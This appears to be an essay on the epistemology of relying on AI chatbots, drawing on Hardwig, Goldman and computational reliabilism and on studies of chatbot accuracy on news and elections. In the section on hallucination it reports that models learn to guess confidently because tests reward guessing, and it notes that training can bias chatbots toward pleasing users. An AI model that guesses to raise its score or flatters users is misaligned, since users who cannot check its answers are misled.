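# Relying on AI systems that know more than their users

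## What it means to depend on a source that knows more than you do

Large language models are programs, trained on very large amounts of text, that answer questions in ordinary language. People use them much as they would use a reference book or an expert, often on questions where they could not tell a right answer from a wrong one. Philosophers call this position epistemic dependence. They named it well before such programs existed and developed most of their ideas about it with human experts in mind.

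In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) imagines a scientist who is preparing a paper and asks Google's Gemini to summarise the literature on a topic he does not know. Suppose he then drops a planned experiment because, according to the summary, other researchers settled the question years ago. He has not read the papers. That would take months, and he may lack the training to judge which are sound. The summary may well be right, but he can judge it only by its content and by what he knows about where it came from.

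A user is epistemically dependent on an AI system when they accept its answer without having the evidence behind it and could not fully assess that evidence if they had it. Someone who asks a stranger the time also lacks the evidence, but is not dependent in this sense because they could check a clock.

### Why depending can be the rational thing to do

Hardwig (1985) began *Epistemic Dependence* by listing things he believed without having the evidence for them: that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car kept stalling because the carburetor needed rebuilding, that his irregular heartbeat was a premature ventricular contraction. He could imagine getting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them, because "intellect is too small and life too short".

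So either most of what he believes is irrational, or a person can have good reason to believe something without having the evidence for it. Hardwig took the second option. Let A be an expert, B a layman and *p* some proposition. Then B can have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe *p*. B has evidence that A carried out the inquiry that *p* requires, but Hardwig denied that this is evidence for *p* itself. He argued that the case for *p* gets no stronger when B learns that A has made it, and that a chain of people who cite one another must end in somebody who has the evidence. Many readers will disagree, since a doctor's word does seem to make a diagnosis more probable. Hardwig anticipated this objection and said that he needs only the weaker claim that B's reasons depend on A's.

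In Hardwig's most extreme case, B relies on A but has not done the inquiry, could not do it, cannot judge the merits of A's evidence and may not even understand it. Hardwig argued that B's belief is still rational, because denying this has an absurd consequence. The members of a complex culture together know far more than any one of them could, so anyone who calls B irrational must say that its members become less rational as the culture's knowledge grows.

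Hardwig concluded that it is sometimes irrational to follow Kant's maxim to think for oneself. He granted that B could study enough to assess some experts, perhaps any given one, but not all of them. If B tried, he would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than a person who deferred. Checking up on the experts does not end his dependence either. A patient who asks another physician, C, about the cardiologist A now relies on C's judgement of A as well as on A's judgement of *p*, which is a longer dependence, though it may be a better one. The layman may raise objections, but he has to let the expert judge whether they are any good.

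Experts also depend on what others know. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. After about 50 person-years of work on the equipment, about 50 physicists spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting the data. Five groups then searched 300,000 interesting events and isolated 47 that showed charmed particles. Many of the paper's authors would not know how a given number in it was produced. According to Hardwig, either a person can know something "vicariously", without possessing the evidence, or the community knows the result and no single member does.

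He did leave the layman some grounds for refusing to defer, all of them about the source rather than the subject. The expert may have a stake in the outcome, be lying, or be covering for colleagues. Such charges count for less among peers, who can test the argument itself. The layman cannot, so these charges make up a large part of any objection he can raise. Deference also gives him no answer when the best experts disagree, or when he has no way to find out who they are.

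If this is right, B benefits mostly from learning about A. That supports the view that a user of an AI system should mainly understand the system's limits and his own responsibility for what he does with its answers, and need not master the facts it holds. How strongly it supports that view depends on whether an AI system can fill A's role. Hardwig used "expert" to mean someone engaged in sustained, relevant inquiry, and it is far from clear that a language model inquires into anything.

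### Testimony, instrument reading, or neither

Philosophers define testimony as any act of one person telling another something, in speech or writing. An article in Communications of the ACM gives this definition and discusses whether research on testimony can help with chatbots. To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will perform as it should, as we do with a colleague or a clock. Trust requires more than reliance. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, draws the usual distinction from the philosopher Annette Baier, that someone we trust can betray us, while something we merely rely on can only disappoint us. On this account, a person who says she trusts a bridge really trusts the people who built and maintain it.

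Freiman gives the example of a driver who believes a road is closed because her car navigation system announces that road number 31 is closed. Most theories of testimony imply that the machine did not tell her this. Freiman finds that they assume a testifier must intend to convey something, be open to assessment as a rational and responsible agent, and be a possible object of trust. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker calls automated announcements at railway stations "fake testimony", but she also grants that a passenger who discovers that a machine is speaking does not lose her grounds for believing what she hears. This suggests that an announcement can give someone grounds for belief even if it is not genuine testimony.

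An alternative is to treat the answer as an instrument reading. *AI as an Epistemic Technology* takes roughly this view: people design AI for inquiry, to analyze data and make predictions, and if any trust in it is appropriate, it is trust in the information rather than the kind we give people. But a chatbot replies to a question with a sentence, whereas an instrument gives a sign, such as the position of a needle. Freiman thinks that neither category fits and proposes a third, "AI-testimony", for output that has propositional content, reaches the hearer with no other human directly involved, and seems to the hearer like a human's. Bell doubts that a new term helps much. He would treat the system *as if* it were a human testifier, the way a scientist uses a model, and keep a list of the ways it differs from one.

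Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, reach the most demanding conclusion, that a machine's output can justify a belief only where some person accepts responsibility for it. They start from the philosopher Robert Brandom's account of assertion, on which asserting something means committing oneself to defend it and act accordingly. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, but does not grab a favourite toy and flee, has not really asserted it. Sparrow and Flenady argue that machines cannot assert anything either, because they cannot bear responsibility for what they do and so cannot take on such commitments. They infer that a machine's output by itself gives us no reason for belief.

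That last inference seems unjustified. Counting a tree's rings is a good reason to believe that the tree is ninety years old, even though nobody vouches for the rings. If Brandom is right, the argument does show that the scientist cannot take Gemini's summary as a commitment by Gemini to defend it, so someone else will have to take responsibility for it.

A harsher view is that ChatGPT produces bullshit, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as speech produced with indifference to truth. Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue this in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), because its makers designed it to produce text that looks factual without any concern for whether it is. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) goes further, calling these systems "formal language models, not knowledge models" and saying that accuracy is not a relevant criterion for their responses and cannot easily become one.

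This may be fair as a description of the process, but it does not settle how often the output is true. A thermometer can be accurate without any concern for the temperature. The claim that accuracy cannot easily become a criterion is also hard to maintain, because developers now train models on mathematics and programming problems whose solutions a computer can check, and reward the correct ones. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) introduces an index to measure a model's indifference to truth, which makes sense only if indifference comes in degrees. The charge still serves as a warning that the same process writes both true and false sentences and can make them equally fluent.

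A better question is whether anything in the making of the system ties its answers to the facts. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) puts the condition this way: a model trained on text inherits the products of human testimony without the standing of a testifier, and the inheritance supports belief only where corrections that tracked the facts survive the selection of the text and the training. The paper predicts that the general patterns of a practice will survive more consistently than its particulars, such as who made a claim, where it came from, and what would count against it. (It also discusses a position of Ruyant's on which chatbot output is a prop in a game of make-believe, though Ruyant limits this to systems that learn nothing directly from the world, and allows that the text becomes news or science when people take it up as such.)

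In Hardwig's chain, B can, at least in principle, trace a claim back from C to A and from A to the evidence. The prediction the scientist receives comes at the end of many such chains, but most of their links are missing. A system that searches the web and cites its sources restores some of them.

So Hardwig's formula needs rewording to fit a machine. B needs good reasons to believe that the system's answers to questions of this kind are mostly true, but B need not believe that the system has reasons for them. "Knowledge from a system" can then mean true information that a person can use, regardless of what the system itself knows. *The Polite Liar* (2025) similarly assesses outputs by whether they function as claims to knowledge. Its two examples are "The capital of France is Paris", which has support, and "Your package arrives Tuesday", which is worded similarly but comes from a system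 with no access to the tracking data.

### What the systems hold and what they lack

Someone who read 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, for seventy years would read about three billion words. Developers train large models on trillions. Few cardiologists have also read the case law on commercial leases, but a model will answer questions on both subjects in seconds. Leading systems have for some years scored at the level of qualified professionals on written exams in medicine and law.

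Examination marks can overstate how useful a model will be in practice, though, because examination questions supply the relevant facts, such as the patient's age, the test results or the disputed clause. In practice, somebody has to notice those facts and pass them on. In the case of Hardwig's car, a model may contain nearly everything published about carburetors, but it won't have the information that this car stalls only after rain unless the owner mentions it, and the owner may not realize that it matters.

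*Claude's Constitution*, the document in which Anthropic sets out how it wants its Claude models to behave, explains why Claude should be slow to act on its own when it comes across apparent evidence of fraud. Claude often has limited context about the wider situation, and it cannot always verify claims, gather more information or consult trusted colleagues. The passage is about taking action, but a system that gives advice has the same limitations.

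Language models also lack knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which of two wells turns salty in August or how a particular judge likes to run her courtroom. More training text will not supply it. They also lack information about recent events, because training stops at some date. A language model without live search has no information about a road that closed this morning, while the navigation system in Freiman's car does. Search helps when somebody has reported the event.

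A person who consults an AI system about her own car, health or lease usually holds part of the evidence herself, often a part that the system can get only from her. She differs in this respect from Hardwig's layman, who is the expert's inferior on the whole question. The system knows more than she does about the general subject but less about her particular case, and most questions that people act on involve both kinds of knowledge.

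### Reliance that responds to reliability

In the constitution Anthropic published on January 21, 2026, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues also accept that people should be able to depend on an AI as they depend on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, even where they cannot easily verify what it tells them. But the AI must be suitably reliable, and "the trust itself needs to be suitably sensitive to this reliability".

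The second condition matters more than it seems to. Suppose a system answers a hundred questions, getting 49 right out of fifty of one kind and 35 right out of fifty of another. One user believes every answer and ends up with 84 true beliefs and 16 false ones. Another believes only the answers of the first kind and takes the other questions elsewhere, so she has 49 true beliefs, one false one and fifty questions still open. The first user has more true beliefs, but he would have believed the system just as firmly if it had been wrong half the time, so he didn't get them by judging the source. The second user's reliance follows the system's record and would shrink if the record got worse.

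A user relies well on a source when they rely on it more where it is more often right and less where it is less often right. This standard does not require the user to have the evidence, so it is compatible with everything Hardwig said. It rules out both blanket belief and blanket refusal, because neither varies with the source's reliability.

Under a further test in the constitution, reliance is acceptable if the person "would endorse [it] on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, and then there is nothing wrong with leaving it to the machine. But someone who has said that she wants to improve her own abilities might not endorse that reliance, even if the code is flawless.

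These are a company's stated intentions for a product it sells, and Anthropic says Claude's behaviour might not always match them. The law professor Yuval Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, points out that the document leaves open what happens when Claude's loyalty to Anthropic conflicts with its commitment to an environment where people's trust is warranted. Hardwig had a similar worry about experts with a stake in the outcome, but here the stake belongs to the company behind the speaker. The Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* objects to the document's comparison of Claude with senior professionals, whom people trust partly because they can lose their licences.

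Neither criticism applies to the standard itself. In practice, though, a user can meet it only if she has some way to learn where the system is reliable. Hardwig's patient could ask other physicians about the cardiologist. A person who depends on an AI system needs a similar independent source. Her own impression of the answers is a poor substitute, because she asked the system about something she couldn't judge herself.

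## Finding out how reliable a system is on the kind of question at hand

Hardwig's patient cannot follow all of his cardiologist's reasoning, but another cardiologist can. Nobody can follow a large language model's working in this way, because it produces each word through billions of arithmetic operations on numbers set during training. A person could never read through them all, and would learn little from trying about whether the answer is true.

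The philosopher Paul Humphreys called this condition epistemic opacity. By his definition, a process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every element of it that bears on whether the result is justified. It is essentially opaque if human beings could never know all those elements because their time and mental capacity are limited. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) distinguish two ways a person can lack this knowledge. The person may have no access to the steps because the machine generates and discards them too fast, or may have a record of every step and still be unable to check them in a reasonable time. An engineer who understands a processor's circuits could account for everything it does to print "hello world", but not for everything it does to run most programs of practical use.

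Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues point out in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* that most users also have no idea which texts a model learned from. In March 2023 one of them asked ChatGPT when Leonardo painted the Mona Lisa, and it answered 1802, while Google Search gave 1503. Nothing a user could see of the process would have warned her that ChatGPT's answer was wrong.

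Some researchers try to make AI systems less opaque by tracing which inputs led to an output. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) describes the program LIME, which fits a simple model around a single prediction. If a system predicts that a patient has flu, LIME can show that sneezing and headache supported the prediction and that the absence of fatigue counted against it. This may help a doctor, but it doesn't show how often the system is right about flu.

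### Believing an opaque process because of its record

*In defense of reliabilist epistemology* quotes a passage in which Humphreys says that computational science will have to stop insisting on transparency. He left open what should replace it, and Durán and Formanek proposed what they call computational reliabilism. It adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman illustrates the theory with an espresso machine. If today's good cup was made by a reliable machine, and not by a bad one by luck, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too, and the drinker doesn't need to know how the machine works.

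Goldman did not require the believer to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek want researchers to have reasons to think it is, and they list four sources of such reasons. The first is verification and validation. Verification establishes that a program correctly solves the equations its makers gave it, and validation compares its results with measurements of the world. The second is robustness analysis, which tests whether differently built models agree. One team, for example, compared two simulations of an influenza epidemic, one following individual Italians and the other following whole populations. The third is the history of successes and failures, and the fourth is expert judgement, which Durán and Formanek consider weak on its own.

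They were writing about computer simulation. Durán later extended the view to machine learning, and he and Jongsma made the same case for medical AI in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms* (2021). Verification doesn't fully carry over to chatbots, because it needs a specification to compare the program with, and nobody can write down in advance the right answer to every question. Judgments of a language model's reliability therefore depend mostly on validation and on its history of use.

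Medicine offers a precedent. The philosopher Alex London has noted that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. *AI as an Epistemic Technology* replies that a patient may accept a good record alone from a doctor, but a doctor who consults a radiologist also expects reasoning. That seems right about what colleagues owe each other, but it doesn't show that patients who took aspirin were unjustified in expecting it to help.

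### How far a record carries

A more serious objection is that a system's record is evidence only about cases like those in it. A record of making good espresso is no reason to expect a machine to make good cocoa. *AI as an Epistemic Technology* adds that good reason to trust one process is not automatically good reason to trust a new technology derived from it. Developers replace their models every few months, so last year's results may be for a system that is no longer available.

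Durán and Formanek would reply that a process that is reliable in one situation is very likely, other things being equal, to be reliable in a similar one. Durán also holds that reliability is a propensity and not merely a track record. A reliable algorithm is one that would mostly give true results over an appropriate range of cases, whether or not those cases ever arise. (*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) treats his view as one about frequencies, and Durán himself says that the choice makes no difference to his argument.)

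This reply helps define reliability but doesn't help much in finding out which people or systems have it. We can't observe a propensity, so we infer it from the cases we have tested, together with some reason to think that the untested ones are similar to them. For a microscope, optics provides that reason, because it predicts that a lens that magnifies onion cells will magnify skin cells too. No comparable theory predicts that a model that is good at tax law will be good at the tax law of a small country, so somebody has to test that as well. The reply works when the tested questions are a fair sample of those the user will ask, or when there are independent grounds for expecting the two sets to be similar. It doesn't support calling a system reliable in general.

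One of Durán's examples illustrates the danger. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people without criminal convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network scored 0.954 on a measure called AUC, which means that, given one photograph from each group, it would rank the two correctly about 95% of the time. Durán misdescribes this as classifying about 95% of faces correctly. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had evidently found a real difference between the groups.

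Durán concludes that the network's score still does not justify believing that anyone is a criminal. He compares it with Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the positions of planets well but was wrong about how they move. A narrower objection is that Wu and Zhang's network had a good record of sorting two collections of photographs, not of telling whether a stranger is a criminal. If the collections differed in how people came to be photographed, or in whom the police tend to arrest, the network could do well on them and still be useless on a stranger's face.

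Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, find another gap between what a machine displays and what its user comes to believe. A rescue robot's screen might show the label "door, 100%". A novice concludes that there is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's weaknesses looks again. The second person's way of forming beliefs is more reliable, although both saw the same output. A published error rate describes only the machine, so a user may be wrong more or less often than that rate.

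### Finding the right record

To use a system's track record, a person has to decide what kind of question she is asking. For example, a Michigan voter who wanted to know in the autumn of 2026 how to register for the congressional elections would need the record on questions about how to vote. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a study by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, which put real voters' questions to seven chatbots. In the October data, 5.1% of all answers contained a clear factual error. Of the answers about how to vote, 13.9% were outdated or inaccurate, a somewhat looser standard, and 5.9% contained errors that could cause someone to lose her vote, for example by missing a deadline.

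The rates also varied by system. On voting questions, Claude was wrong or out of date one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. A voter who used Claude but relied on the overall figure of 5.1% would greatly underestimate her risk. Claude gave registration deadlines for one Michigan district that were later than the real ones. She should use the narrowest category for which there are results, unless it has too few graded answers to give a reliable rate. "Registration deadlines in Michigan" fits her case better than "how to vote", but it will have far fewer graded answers.

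How the graders worked also matters. A day before the vote, the news agency AFP reported that Forum AI, a company that evaluates models, had found at least one factual error in nearly 40% of answers about the same elections. That is almost eight times the nonprofit's figure. Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) points out that AFP did not report how many questions Forum AI had asked or how it had scored the answers. Harder questions, different models or a stricter definition of an error could each explain the difference. Forum AI's chief executive, Campbell Brown, has a point when she complains that developers grade their own models, but an outsider's percentage is also not much use to readers who don't know how it was produced.

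*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, found at least one significant issue in 45% of AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. This is the figure people quote most often for news. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorialising, recording no issues, some issues or significant issues on each.

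The 45% includes answers with problems other than false statements. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, and a true statement could fail on sourcing if its citation was broken or irrelevant. Significant accuracy problems occurred in 20% of answers. Gemini raised the total, with significant issues in 76% of its answers against 30% to 37% for the others, again mostly because of its sourcing. The journalists had also asked the assistants to use reporting from the journalists' own organisations where possible, which ordinary users rarely do. Working for publishers who compete with the assistants for readers gave the journalists both an interest in the result and the knowledge to judge it.

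The results for individual questions are probably more useful than the total. Not counting sourcing problems, the journalists found significant issues in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and 14% of answers about where Elon Musk comes from. The figure rose to 47% for the number of deaths in the Myanmar earthquake and 48% for whether Trump was starting a trade war. The assistants did worst when the facts were changing quickly, the details were intricate or the answer depended on separating fact from opinion.

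All these answers date from the first half of 2025, and systems change. In the BBC's part of the study, the share of answers with significant issues had already fallen from 51% to 37% since its previous round. The EBU was still citing the 2025 results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Markowska's *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (2026) reported that a Polish readership institute repeated the study and found similar problems.

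In a newer test, the fact-checking organisation Full Fact put the same 22 questions to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, the answers were usually right and the systems resisted well-established falsehoods, but they did less well with recent changes. On 15 September DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as British prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Several systems gave the correct date for England's last major football trophy, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others. A person who asked once and got the right answer would not have known that the answer might be different the next day.

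#### Wrong answers and refusals

Anyone reading such results should also separate wrong answers from refusals to answer. If one system answers all of 100 questions and gets 60 right, while another answers 55, gets 52 right and declines the rest, a test that reports only the number of right answers ranks the first system higher. But the first system's answers are wrong 40% of the time, while the second's are wrong in 3 of 55 cases, or about 5%. The second is a much better source for someone who cannot check the answers, even if she has to look elsewhere for nearly half of what she wants to know.

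Refusals can also make a system look less accurate than it is. Mehmeti (2026), in *When chatbots become 'answer engines'*, describes a test of 100 prompts on disputed political and historical questions, mostly about Kosovo and the western Balkans. ChatGPT and DeepSeek gave mostly accurate answers. The Russian chatbot Alice did worse, partly because it refused or evaded more questions. Giving no answer is a different failing from giving a false one, because the user knows that she still has to find the answer. Refusals hardly mattered in the EBU study, where the assistants declined 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), down from 3% in the BBC's first round. If the systems have become less willing to decline, they may now be giving bad answers to some of the questions they used to decline.

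#### Results from a neighbouring task

Even a well-designed test may concern a task that only resembles the user's. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a test in which NPR and the company NewsGuard put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv, when Russia had shelled it. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. The test is good evidence about spotting known falsehoods but poor evidence about answering questions on registration deadlines. The result for summaries shows that the chatbots' success may not even extend to another product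 from the same company.

The journalism professor Jean-Hugues Roy got his Québec news from seven chatbots for a month, and asked them for the exact URL of an article for each item. Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* reports that 311 of the 839 URLs led to an actual article, and only 142 of those articles matched what the chatbot had said about them. A system that answers questions about the news well can still be unreliable at citing its sources.

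Differences in the set-up matter too. Anthropic objected to the election study because the researchers had sent some of their questions through a programming interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The objection was reasonable, and the researchers were right to respond by comparing the interface with the website, where they found similar results. A user can likewise ask whether a test was recent and whether it used her language, her version of the system and her web search setting.

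### Why models guess

People who don't know a birthday will usually admit it, but a language model may well make up a date. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) offers a statistical explanation, with one part for each of the two main stages of training.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a very large body of text. Kalai and colleagues argue that this would lead to errors even if every sentence in the text were true. To produce only valid statements, a model must in effect be able to distinguish them from invalid ones, and some facts follow no pattern that would help it do so. A model can learn the regularities of spelling, but nothing about a person's name indicates their birthday. The model can retain a birthday that occurs many times in the text, but if the date occurs only once or not at all, it may have learned only what birthdays look like in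 general. Kalai and colleagues derive a rough lower limit on errors from this. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text occur exactly once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. They also asked three popular systems for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and none gave the right title or year.

In the second stage, developers train the model to be useful, and they could teach it to admit ignorance. But according to Kalai and colleagues, the usual tests reward guessing. Most of them give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a one in ten chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. A developer who wants high scores will end up with a model that guesses.

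The proposed remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. Suppose a test sets a confidence threshold *t*, gives one point for a right answer and none for "I don't know", and deducts *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability *p* of being right then gains from answering, on average, only if *p* is greater than *t*. If *t* is 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a guess with a 60% chance of being right scores an average of 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points, and the model scores higher by saying that it does not know.

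This account doesn't fit all the errors above. DeepSeek got the name of the British prime minister wrong because its information was out of date, not because the name is rare. The earlier version of the mathematics, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, also uses a special notion of fact. *Innovation* (2026) explains that a fact there is whatever belongs to the range of documents the model learns from. In this sense, a model that learned from Wikipedia would hallucinate if it stated a truth that Wikipedia lacks, but not if it repeated one of Wikipedia's mistakes. Users can still predict roughly from this account that errors will occur in specific facts about obscure people, places and works, which a model will describe as fluently as it describes famous ones.

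### What a clean run of checks proves

If no published result fits her questions, a user can run a small test herself by asking the system questions whose answers she can look up elsewhere and counting the mistakes. Suppose she checks 60 answers and finds no mistakes. The system's error rate could still be above zero, so she wants to know how high it could be without making that result surprising.

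If the error rate is *p* and the checks are independent, the chance of 60 right answers in a row is (1 − *p*)^60, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 4.9%. If the system made mistakes more often than that, she would see a run like hers less than once in twenty attempts. Statisticians call this error rate a 95% upper bound. One mistake among the 60 would raise the bound to nearly 8%. With 300 clean checks the bound is about 1%, and with ten it is 26%, so a few correct answers from a chatbot are weak evidence that it is reliable. For longer runs without a mistake, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of checks.

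A large number of answers can provide few independent tests of a system. Full Fact's design would produce about 7,700 answers if every system replied every day, but to only 22 different questions. Asking a question again the next day shows whether the answer is stable, but adds very little evidence about how the system would do on a new question.

The sample must also come from the questions that the user will actually ask. Take a system that is right 95% of the time overall, and suppose that nine-tenths of the questions in the test are common and one-tenth rare:

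| Kind of question | Asked | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 900 | 891 | 9 | 99% |
| Rare | 100 | 59 | 41 | 59% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 95% |

The rare questions make up a tenth of the test and account for 41 of its 50 mistakes. Someone who asks only rare questions gets correct answers 59% of the time, and if half of her questions are rare, the figure is 79%, still far below the overall 95%. Her own checks might not reveal this, because the answers that are easiest to look up are mostly answers to common questions. Sixty checks on common questions would find no mistakes more than half the time, and she would then correctly infer an error rate below 5% for common questions. If she assumed the same rate for rare ones, she would underestimate their error rate by a factor of eight or more. She needs a separate sample of rare questions, and even a small one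 would be enough to reveal the problem, since about four in ten of the answers would be wrong.

How low an error rate has to be depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Schmidt and Blatt criticise computational reliabilism for not saying how often a process must be right to count as reliable, and argue that the threshold should rise with the moral stakes. An upper bound of 5% on the error rate is fine for choosing a film, but 1% may be too high for a police officer whose robot is exploring a suspected bomb laboratory. Few people will carry out 300 checks, let alone the thousands that a tighter bound requires. Schmidt and Blatt therefore think that most users will have to depend mainly on certification by independent bodies. Those users would be relying on Hardwig's longer chain, with the certifier in place of the second physician.

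### When the answer key is wrong

A certifier can grade a system's answers only by comparing them with something. Whatever is used to show that a system is reliable must itself be reliable. Durán and Formanek recognised this difficulty for simulations. A researcher who relies on a model of how neighbourhoods become segregated also relies on the program that supplied its random starting positions, and if that program is faulty, so are the results. Durán and Formanek admitted that they could not say where this chain of reliance ends. For language models, it often ends with an answer key that people wrote, which may contain mistakes.

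Errors in a test's answer key hardly mattered when systems were much worse than the experts who wrote it, but they matter now. FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to compare models. Reviewers have found errors in some of the problems, even though mathematicians wrote them with care, so less careful tests at the edge of human knowledge may well contain errors nobody has found.

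Suppose an answer key is wrong on 50 of 1,000 questions, and a system is wrong on ten others. The system's true accuracy is 99%, but it disagrees with the key on 60 questions and so scores 94%, even though it is right on 50 of those 60. A weaker system that had learned the key's mistakes from the same textbooks could score higher. Once a system makes fewer errors than the key, a higher score is no longer good evidence of a better system.

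Graders can find errors in the key by rechecking the disagreements. But if they recheck only those, they will miss the questions on which the system and the key give the same wrong answer, so the revised key will overstate the system's accuracy. It would be fairer to recheck a random sample of all the questions, including those where everyone agrees. Even this requires people who can work out the right answer with enough effort. In mathematics, formal proofs that a computer can check remove some of the need for such people, but most subjects have no equivalent.

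One way to measure a system's reliability is to compare its predictions with what happens. The grader doesn't need to know the answer in advance, because she can record the prediction and wait for the outcome. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, earned its reputation partly in contests where the organisers compared predictions with structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published. The judges could use those measurements to grade the predictions without being better than the program at predicting shapes.

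Drugs can be judged in the same way. Durán describes how a team used BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data, to identify the rheumatoid arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. He asks what justified the team in believing the result. At the time, they had some knowledge of the biology and whatever record the system had. Randomised trials later found that the drug reduced deaths among hospital patients, so doctors who prescribed it after that did not need to rely on BenevolentAI. Likewise, if a system designs an antenna whose shape no engineer can explain, engineers can still build it and measure the signal.

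Successes like these are evidence that the particular drug or antenna works. Measuring the system's reliability also requires counting the drugs and antennas that failed, which companies have less reason to publicise. Sixty predictions that all came true give the same bound of about 5% as sixty clean checks, provided that someone recorded them beforehand and left none out. Such a record builds up slowly, and a model may go out of use before the results are in. A drug's success is also only weak evidence that the system has correctly explained why the drug works. Ptolemy's predictions, for example, were a good reason to expect Mars where he said it would be, but not to accept his account of its motion.

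Some questions can't be settled by any measurement or later event, such as whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator, which was one of the questions in the EBU study. A system's record of accuracy can still cover the election results, laws and court rulings on which an answer would rest. But the user has to judge from the arguments whether these amount to dictatorship, or accept the conclusion of someone whose judgement she has other reasons to respect.

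## Reading the signs in a single answer

Suppose a user has found that a system is right about 80% of the time on questions like hers. She can't use that record to tell whether a particular answer is right, because it gives every answer of that kind the same probability. So she looks at how sure the answer sounds, how detailed it is and how well argued it is.

### Goldman's novice

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. A novice, in his sense, either has no opinions on the subject or doesn't trust them enough to judge the experts by. She can check some of an expert's statements herself, which Goldman called exoteric statements. But most of the premises in an expert's argument are esoteric, meaning she can't find out whether they are true. She is also badly placed to judge how strongly they support the conclusion.

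Hardwig had described a layperson's reliance on experts as blind. Goldman thought this too pessimistic, because a novice who lacks an expert's reasons may still have reasons of her own for thinking that one expert's case is better than the other's. He listed five kinds of evidence that could supply them:

- the arguments each expert gives for her own view and against her rival's
- agreement from other experts
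- assessments by people qualified to judge the experts, including degrees and licences
- signs of interest or bias
- the experts' track records

Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence, because a novice who can't judge an expert's prediction when it is made can check it once the event has happened. But a record is evidence about the system as a whole, and the user has already counted it in her 80%.

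Credentials carry over less well to AI systems. A medical degree is good evidence about a doctor partly because people who can pass the exams can usually do much of the other work medicine requires. Inferring broad competence from narrow success is unsafe with an AI system. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) call this inference the fallacy of composition in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*.

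Evidence of bias still counts. Goldman cited a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs in which 38% of those sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A chatbot's developer has an interest in pleasing users, and training can turn that interest into a bias in the chatbot's answers.

Agreement is harder to use than it looks. Let H be a claim that one expert, X, believes. On Goldman's analysis, when the novice learns that a second expert, Y, believes it too, she should multiply the odds of H by this ratio:

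P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

If Y believes whatever X believes, the probability that he agrees with X is 1 whether H is true or false, so his opinion adds nothing. It also adds nothing if he follows X only 40% of the time, as long as he is no more likely to do so when H is true. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but denies that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions holds in general. A follower may have had good reasons for choosing whom to follow. Two language models that learned from much the same text can share its mistakes, so their agreement will usually be weaker evidence than agreement between two physicians who examined a patient separately.

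That leaves the arguments, the only one of the five that a single answer normally contains. A novice can use an argument directly, by seeing for herself that the premises are true and support the conclusion, or indirectly, by inferring from how well someone argues that the person knows the subject and is therefore probably right. Goldman's main example of the indirect route is a debate in which one expert rebuts everything the other offers and is never rebutted. He also mentioned quick and smooth replies, but considered them a much weaker sign, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them without superior knowledge. A chatbot usually answers without an opponent, so a user who takes the indirect route has to rely mostly on smoothness.

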